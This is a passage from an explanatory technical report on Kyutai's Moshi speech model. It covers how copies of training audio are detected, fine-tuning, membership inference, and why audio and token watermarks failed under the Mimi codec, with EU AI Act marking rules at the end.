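Défossez and colleagues first searched the samples by both sound and text, but text caught more of the copies. They then checked the matches by hand and discarded any that were not exact. This was a reasonable way to count copies of one known passage, but it would miss a sample that reproduced a stranger's voice or a background melody with different words, and those risks make regurgitation worse in speech than in text.

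Researchers who study text models have a similar problem. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that most of them count only exact matches. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, cites the objection that defining memorisation this way is too strict and misses subtler cases.

The number of copies an audit finds can depend heavily on the detector. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched a music model's training data for matches to its output and had listeners judge the candidates. The listeners confirmed 32 copies. The team's own detector, which compares compositions, found 29 of them, while a test for identical audio tokens from earlier work on the music model MusicGen found none.

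The comparison somewhat favours the team's detector, because the detector helped select the candidates and the listeners were authors of the paper. Even so, an auditor who relied on the token test would have reported no copying. Kyutai's fingerprints are a different method, and the music tutorial offers some support for them because comparing mel-spectrograms detected copies more reliably than comparing embeddings in one type of audio model.

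Kim and colleagues also found one copy that the model's inputs could not explain. The copy reappeared in all eight new attempts with the original inputs, but in none of the eight without the accompanying music. As with Moshi's three-second prompt, a specific cue led the model to produce something it would otherwise rarely produce.

### Whether fine-tuning hides the copies

Kyutai also tested models with separate streams for the two speakers, including the fine-tuned one, and found no copies in any of four set-ups. The protocol specifies 100,000 samples per model, but in the discussion Défossez and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model did not produce the segment "out of 1000 generations". The difference matters. If the fine-tuned model still copied the passage in 0.19% of unprompted samples, the probability of seeing no copy in 1,000 would be:

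(1 − 0.0019)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15

A model no better than the raw one would pass the test about 15% of the time. With 100,000 samples, that probability would be practically zero. The prompted runs of the two-stream models are more convincing. The raw model copied the passage in 98.4% of such samples, so luck could not explain a complete absence of copies.

Défossez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning "could potentially be over-ridden" and may not be enough to prevent regurgitation. This is a serious limitation for open weights, because anyone can train the model further and perhaps undo the earlier fine-tuning. Deduplication is more robust, because further training cannot bring back a recording that was never in the training data unless someone adds it to the new data. The team also acknowledges that there is currently no way to prevent these problems fully, and sees regulation as part of the answer.

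Another possible safeguard works while the model is running. Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance*, steered Stable Audio Open away from its nearest training example whenever the output came too close. Average similarity to the training audio fell from 0.69 to 0.40, but the score for following the user's prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.14. Even if adapted to a speech model, the method would suit Moshi poorly because it needs access to the training data, which Kyutai has not published, and users could switch it off on their own machines.

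The law may treat a model that only stores a recording differently from one that also plays it back. In July 2026 a Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for music. The dispute involved hits such as "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The court held that a model contains a copy of a song if people can get the song back out of it, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It compared this to compressed formats such as MP3. The judgment is not final, and a British court took the opposite view in a case about images.

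There is no evidence that Moshi contains a protected song. If it did, fine-tuning that only hides the stored recording might not be enough to avoid infringement under the Munich court's reasoning, and every download of the weights could pass on another copy.

### What outsiders can check

People who suspect that Kyutai used their recordings have little evidence to work with. Researchers can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular item. But to validate such a test, they need to know what was in the training data, and most developers of audio language models do not publish it, as *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) points out.

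They therefore studied two models with documented training data, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. They measured how often the test ranked a training recording above an unused one, so guessing would score 50%. On the speech collection LibriSpeech, the test scored 93.8% for Audio Flamingo 3. But a simple classifier scored 99.8% without using the model, just from differences in sound between the training recordings and the unused ones. On collections without such differences, the scores were close to 50%.

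On VoxPopuli, another speech collection, the scores of 62.0% and 68.1% fell to about 50% when a synthetic voice replaced the original speaker. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models memorize a particular voice together with its words. That is plausible, but the simple classifier scored 66.7% on the same collection, so differences in recording quality may explain much of the result. Both models answer in text, so the findings may not fully apply to a model that speaks.

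The risk appears to be greater after fine-tuning on a small set of voices. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three text-to-speech models and tried to identify the training material from the models' output alone. On the same kind of scale, they scored from 80% to nearly 100% for recognising whether a speaker was in the data, and 80% to 90% for individual recordings. Their most effective method was to give the model a recording and its transcript and ask it to say the same words again.

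Moshi's last training stage used synthetic speech, with Moshi's lines in an actor's voice, so a leak of that speech would probably reveal little. But the stage before used real people's telephone calls from the Fisher dataset, and Kyutai reports no test of whether Moshi reveals who took part in them. A company that adapts Moshi to recordings of its customers or staff takes a similar risk, because the adapted model might reveal whose voices it learned from.

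### An index of the demo's output

Kyutai can also use the fingerprints to recognise Moshi's own speech. When the online demo generates audio, the system can compute its signatures and store them in an index. To check whether a suspicious clip came from the demo, Kyutai can compute the clip's signatures and look for consistent matches in the index. This does not change the sound, so a user has no added mark to remove.

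Défossez and colleagues report no tests of this on shortened or compressed clips, or on clips recorded from a loudspeaker. They designed the signatures mainly for deduplication, where speed mattered more. For that use, they left out the tolerance for small timing errors, which might help with damaged clips.

A more basic limit, which the team acknowledges, is that the index works only where Kyutai has access to the machine that generates the speech. When people run Moshi on their own computers, Kyutai receives neither the audio nor its signatures. It also cannot compute the signatures in advance, because the model's speech depends on the conversation and on random choices. A match is therefore good evidence that a clip came from the demo, but an unmatched clip could still have come from a downloaded copy.

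## Why watermarking Moshi's speech failed

A watermark is a signal added to generated audio that listeners do not notice but a detector can recognise. Because the watermark is part of the audio, it could in principle also identify speech generated by downloaded copies of Moshi, which Kyutai's index of the demo's output does not cover.

Press reports from the July 2024 launch disagreed about whether Moshi's speech was watermarked. TechRadar wrote that Kyutai was still working on watermarking, while Xataka On's *Moshi, a Real-Time AI Assistant, Is Challenging Silicon Valley From Europe* reported that Moshi's output already included a watermark. Kyutai did not mention watermarking in its press release. In the September paper, which supports TechRadar's account, Défossez and colleagues describe trying two kinds of watermark on Moshi's speech, neither of which worked well enough to use. Neither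 The Decoder's list of released components nor the model card mentions a watermarking tool, so the released code very probably adds no watermark.

### A mark added to the finished sound

Kyutai tested AudioSeal, an open-source method that San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. Alexandre Défossez co-authored both that paper and the Moshi paper.

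AudioSeal consists of two neural networks trained together, a generator and a detector. The generator takes a recording and produces a faint signal of the same length, the watermark, which the software adds to the original. The detector gives every sample of a recording, 16,000 per second, a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the watermark. The detection score is the average over the whole clip, and by default AudioSeal flags clips that score above 0.5. The watermark can also carry a 16-bit message that identifies the version of the model.

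AudioSeal relies on auditory masking to keep its mark inaudible. People do not hear a quiet sound that coincides with a louder one in the same frequency range, so training penalises the mark wherever it is loud compared with the speech around it. Training also exposes the marked audio to filters, noise, echo and compression, so that the detector learns to find the mark after ordinary editing. San Roman and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 96% across 15 test conditions, and 98% after compression with EnCodec, an earlier neural codec. They chose the best threshold for each condition afterwards, which somewhat inflates the results.

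Défossez and colleagues ran AudioSeal on 1,000 samples of Moshi's speech and averaged the detection scores:

| Audio | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Never marked | 0.0855 | 0.2474 |
| Marked, unchanged | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Marked, with pink noise | 0.7093 | 0.9019 |
| Marked, after the RVQGAN codec | 0.1101 | 0.2662 |
| Marked, after Mimi | 0.0805 | 0.2404 |

Noise weakened the watermark, but the average detection score stayed above the default threshold, and detection improved with longer clips. After passing through Mimi, watermarked speech scored slightly lower than speech that had never been watermarked. Défossez and colleagues concluded that this kind of watermark was useless for Moshi.

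Mimi works at 24,000 samples per second and AudioSeal at 16,000, so Kyutai also had to resample the audio twice in the Mimi test. The resampling is unlikely to explain the result. San Roman and colleagues still detected the mark perfectly after resampling, and RVQGAN, which Kyutai ran at 16,000 samples per second, damaged the mark almost as much as Mimi did.

The more likely cause is that Mimi keeps very little information. It compresses ordinary 16-bit sound at its sampling rate from 384,000 bits per second to about 1,100. Kyutai trained it to preserve how speech sounds to a listener, not the exact waveform. An inaudible mark doesn't change how speech sounds, so training did not push Mimi to encode it, and the decoder rebuilds the speech without the mark. *Latent-Mark* (2026) gives a similar explanation for neural codecs in general.

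Later measurements fit this account. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that AudioSeal's detector found every marked clip after MP3 compression at 32,000 bits per second, about 29 times Mimi's rate. After compression with the neural codec DAC, it found 91.0% of them at the lightest setting tested and 55.2% at the strongest. It found none after compression with another codec, TiCodec.

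*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) reports the same pattern with EnCodec. AudioSeal's score fell from 0.84 at 12,000 bits per second to 0.61 at 3,000, where 0.50 is chance. The paper's own method places the watermark in a codec's internal representation of speech, where compression is less likely to discard it. This method averaged 0.88 over six codec settings, against 0.70 for AudioSeal, but both scored 0.50 with WavTokenizer, which compresses speech extremely heavily. Neither comparison included Mimi, whose bitrate is well below the lowest EnCodec setting.

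A clip can also lose its watermark by accident when it passes through a neural codec. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) points out that these codecs are now common in both compression and speech generation.

### A mark in the choice of tokens

Kyutai then tried to put the watermark into Moshi's choice of tokens. Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner had proposed this approach for text in 2023, as had John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The watermark uses a secret key to bias the model's random draw of each token, and anyone with the key can test for the bias.

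*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) explains Kirchenbauer's version. The software hashes the key and the previous h tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a fraction γ of the tokens, and a "red" list, then adds a bonus δ to the raw score of every green token. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. The lists change with the context, so no token has a permanent advantage.

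Aaronson and Kirchner instead use the hash to give each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. The model picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability, and the detector looks for unusually high values of r.

To test a text for Kirchenbauer's mark, the detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens, G, among all N tokens. An unmarked text should contain about γN of them. The test measures how far the count exceeds this, in standard deviations:

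z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the detector examines 100 tokens, which is eight seconds of one of Mimi's eight levels. Chance would produce about 25 green tokens. If there are 45, z is 20/4.33, or about 4.6, and unmarked material would very rarely score that high. This method has an advantage over AudioSeal because its false alarm rate follows from the mathematics instead of from a neural network's behaviour.

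### Tokens that change when Mimi encodes them again

The detector needs tokens, but a clip found online contains only sound, so Mimi has to encode it again. This often produces different tokens from the originals, even if nobody has edited the clip. The problem rarely occurs with text. When Jovanović and colleagues converted tokens from the language model Llama 3.1 into text and back, 99.5% stayed the same.

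Défossez and colleagues measured how often each token survived in 1,000 one-minute samples. They also shifted the audio by up to 40 milliseconds, half the length of one Mimi step:

| Token | No shift | 10 ms | 20 ms | 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (linguistic) | 0.766 | 0.731 | 0.653 | 0.483 |
| Second | 0.550 | 0.376 | 0.307 | 0.267 |
| Fourth | 0.352 | 0.176 | 0.146 | 0.137 |
| Eighth | 0.303 | 0.182 | 0.159 | 0.150 |

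Mimi's training rewards a reconstruction that sounds right, and different tokens can stand for nearly the same sound. An error in the first token also spreads to the other levels, because it changes what remains for them to encode. Shifts in timing matter in practice because a clip cut from a longer recording will rarely start exactly at the start of one of Mimi's steps.

A changed token does further damage when it is part of the context for the hash, because the detector then reconstructs the wrong lists. Suppose the hash uses the four preceding first-level tokens. The detector can check a token properly only if all five survive. If the errors are independent, the probability is:

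0.766⁵ ≈ 0.26 without a shift

0.483⁵ ≈ 0.03 after a shift of 40 milliseconds

Real errors may cluster in difficult passages, in which case more groups of five would survive intact. Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, make the same simplifying assumption and derive the expected test result:

expected z = √N · (g − γ)/√(γ(1 − γ)) · r^(h+1)

Here g is the fraction of the model's generated tokens that are green, and r is the probability that a token survives. Because z grows only with the square root of N, the detector needs far more audio to make up for lost tokens. By this formula, a watermark that could be detected in ten seconds of speech if every token survived takes about 2.4 minutes to detect with four tokens of context and no shift, and about four hours after the 40-millisecond shift.

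A shorter context would help, but Défossez and colleagues found that it made degenerate speech much more likely. They compare this to the repetition text models can fall into. With no context, the same tokens are green throughout the conversation, which steers the model towards the same sounds. With one token of context, each token always has the same favoured successors, so the model can get caught in a loop. The team called its attempt a negative result.

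### Repairing the token watermark

Défossez and colleagues suggested marking only the first levels of tokens and making the hash depend less on earlier steps. In early experiments, this made the tokens considerably more stable, but not stable enough. They also suggested training the codec to return the same tokens after re-encoding, ideally even after a small shift in time.

Kyutai also considered marking Moshi's text instead of its audio. This would suit the model, which already generates each word as text before producing the audio. But text offers fewer choices in which to hide a mark, so a short conversation would not contain enough evidence to detect one. The detector would also need a reliable transcript.

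Jovanović and colleagues tested the first two ideas on Moshi in 2025, as a small addition to their work on images. They retrained Mimi's decoder and a copy of its encoder so that the copy recovered more of the original tokens. Moshi kept the original encoder and did not need retraining. They marked the first four levels, with no context and a bonus of 2, and generated 1,000 clips of 12 seconds. The table gives the percentage of marked clips detected when the test wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. MOSNet rates sound quality automatically, and it gave unmarked speech 3.80.

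| Method | Unedited | Filters and noise | Timing changes | Neural codecs | MOSNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token mark, original Mimi | 97 | 62 | 24 | 80 | 3.82 |
| Token mark, retrained Mimi | 99 | 64 | 14 | 84 | 3.83 |
| Token mark, Mimi retrained on distorted audio | 99 | 80 | 24 | 86 | 3.73 |
| AudioSeal | 100 | 84 | 55 | 85 | 3.78 |

Kyutai seems to have given up on token watermarks too early, since the detector found the watermark in 97% of unedited clips even with the original Mimi. Four levels supply 600 tokens in 12 seconds, and because the watermark doesn't use context, reading it from one token doesn't require the preceding tokens to survive. Retraining Mimi helped mainly against filters and noise.

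The results are less reassuring about the quality of the speech, because Kyutai had worried about repetitive output, and Défossez and colleagues had found that MOSNet misses that kind of fault. A false alarm rate of 1% is also high for a large platform, which would wrongly flag ten million of every billion unmarked clips. AudioSeal did so well in the last test because the codecs were DAC and EnCodec, not Mimi.

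Milis and colleagues found a way to leave the codec unchanged. They noticed that Mimi tends to replace a token with one of the same few others. They passed a large set of recordings through the codec twice, counted the replacements and used an algorithm to group tokens that often replaced each other. The watermark then makes whole groups green or red, so swapping one token for another in its group doesn't change its color. In the formula, the chance that a token stays in its group replaces the lower chance that it stays identical.

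The strength of the evidence rose sharply on Moshi's conversational speech. Milis and colleagues express this strength as −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability that unmarked audio would give an equally strong result. A score of 2 corresponds to a false alarm rate of 1%, and each additional point makes a false alarm ten times less likely.

| Method | Unedited | After EnCodec | After cropping | After a speed change |
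|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token mark | 8.51 | 2.59 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| Jovanović and colleagues, retrained Mimi | 17.44 | 2.82 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Milis and colleagues, grouped tokens | 42.47 | 32.64 | 16.48 | 26.49 |

These are averages, so some clips score much lower. Evidence was also weaker with audiobook excerpts as prompts, at 22.77 for unedited clips and 9.70 after cropping. Milis and colleagues still name timing changes as the method's main limitation, and they did not test passing the audio through Mimi again. Their automatic quality ratings hardly changed, but no human listeners rated the clips.

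This progress would mainly be useful for a hosted service. Jovanović and colleagues assume that outsiders can reach the model only through its provider and cannot use the tokenizer, but Kyutai had published both. The researchers also note that fixed lists are easy to reverse-engineer in text, and had hoped that a hidden tokenizer would make this harder.

### A mark that stays in the weights

Open weights pose a more basic problem. The software that draws the tokens, rather than the model itself, adds a token watermark, so people who run Moshi on their own computers can leave it out. Défossez and colleagues cite the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose users could disable its watermark by changing one line of code.

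In the model card for its text-to-speech model TTS 1.6B, Kyutai repeats this argument for leaving out a watermark. It adds that in its early experiments, Mimi removed every watermark used by existing text-to-speech systems, whereas the Moshi paper reports a test of AudioSeal alone. Kyutai restricted voice cloning instead, supplying a set of ready-made voices and withholding the cloning function "to prevent abuse", as Kyutai (2025) explained in its announcement. It later relaxed this restriction with Pocket TTS.

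A watermark would be harder to switch off if the model had learned it during training. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tried this with the music generator MusicGen in *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models*. They first trained a version of AudioSeal to survive MusicGen's codec, EnCodec, by passing half of the training batches through EnCodec. They then marked 20,000 hours of music and trained MusicGen on the result. The model learned to produce marked music without a separate watermarking step that a user could skip.

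The detector found 98.6% of the smaller model's 15-second clips and wrongly flagged about 2 in 10,000 unmarked ones. Listeners rated the music about as highly as music from an ordinary MusicGen model. The mark also survived when the team replaced the decoder that turns tokens into sound. Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* that marks in training music can noticeably change a model's output. Researchers call this property radioactivity, and *LambdaMark* (2026) proposes using it to protect people's recordings from voice cloning.

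Further training weakens the mark, however. San Roman and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on unmarked music for a tenth as many steps as its original training. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector still found 76.5% of clips with the gentlest setting, but less than 2% with the strongest settings. The team argues that such a model is so far from the original that its owner might as well have trained a new one. But their measure compares the output with the original training music, so good music in a different style would also score badly. Fine-tuning for a tenth of the steps also takes much less computation than starting again.

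The method would be difficult to apply to Moshi. It requires training the model from scratch, with a mark that survives Moshi's codec, Mimi, which has about half the bitrate of MusicGen's. It also cannot help with the weights Kyutai released in 2024. Even in a new model, the mark might fade as developers adapt the model, which Kyutai encourages.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of new systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible, given the costs and the state of the art. Free and open-source systems must also comply, although the Act exempts them from many of its other rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market, so the date for older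 services built on Moshi depends on the final form of that amendment. The duty falls on the provider of a finished system, so a company that builds a voice service on Moshi must add its own mark rather than rely on Kyutai's release to comply.
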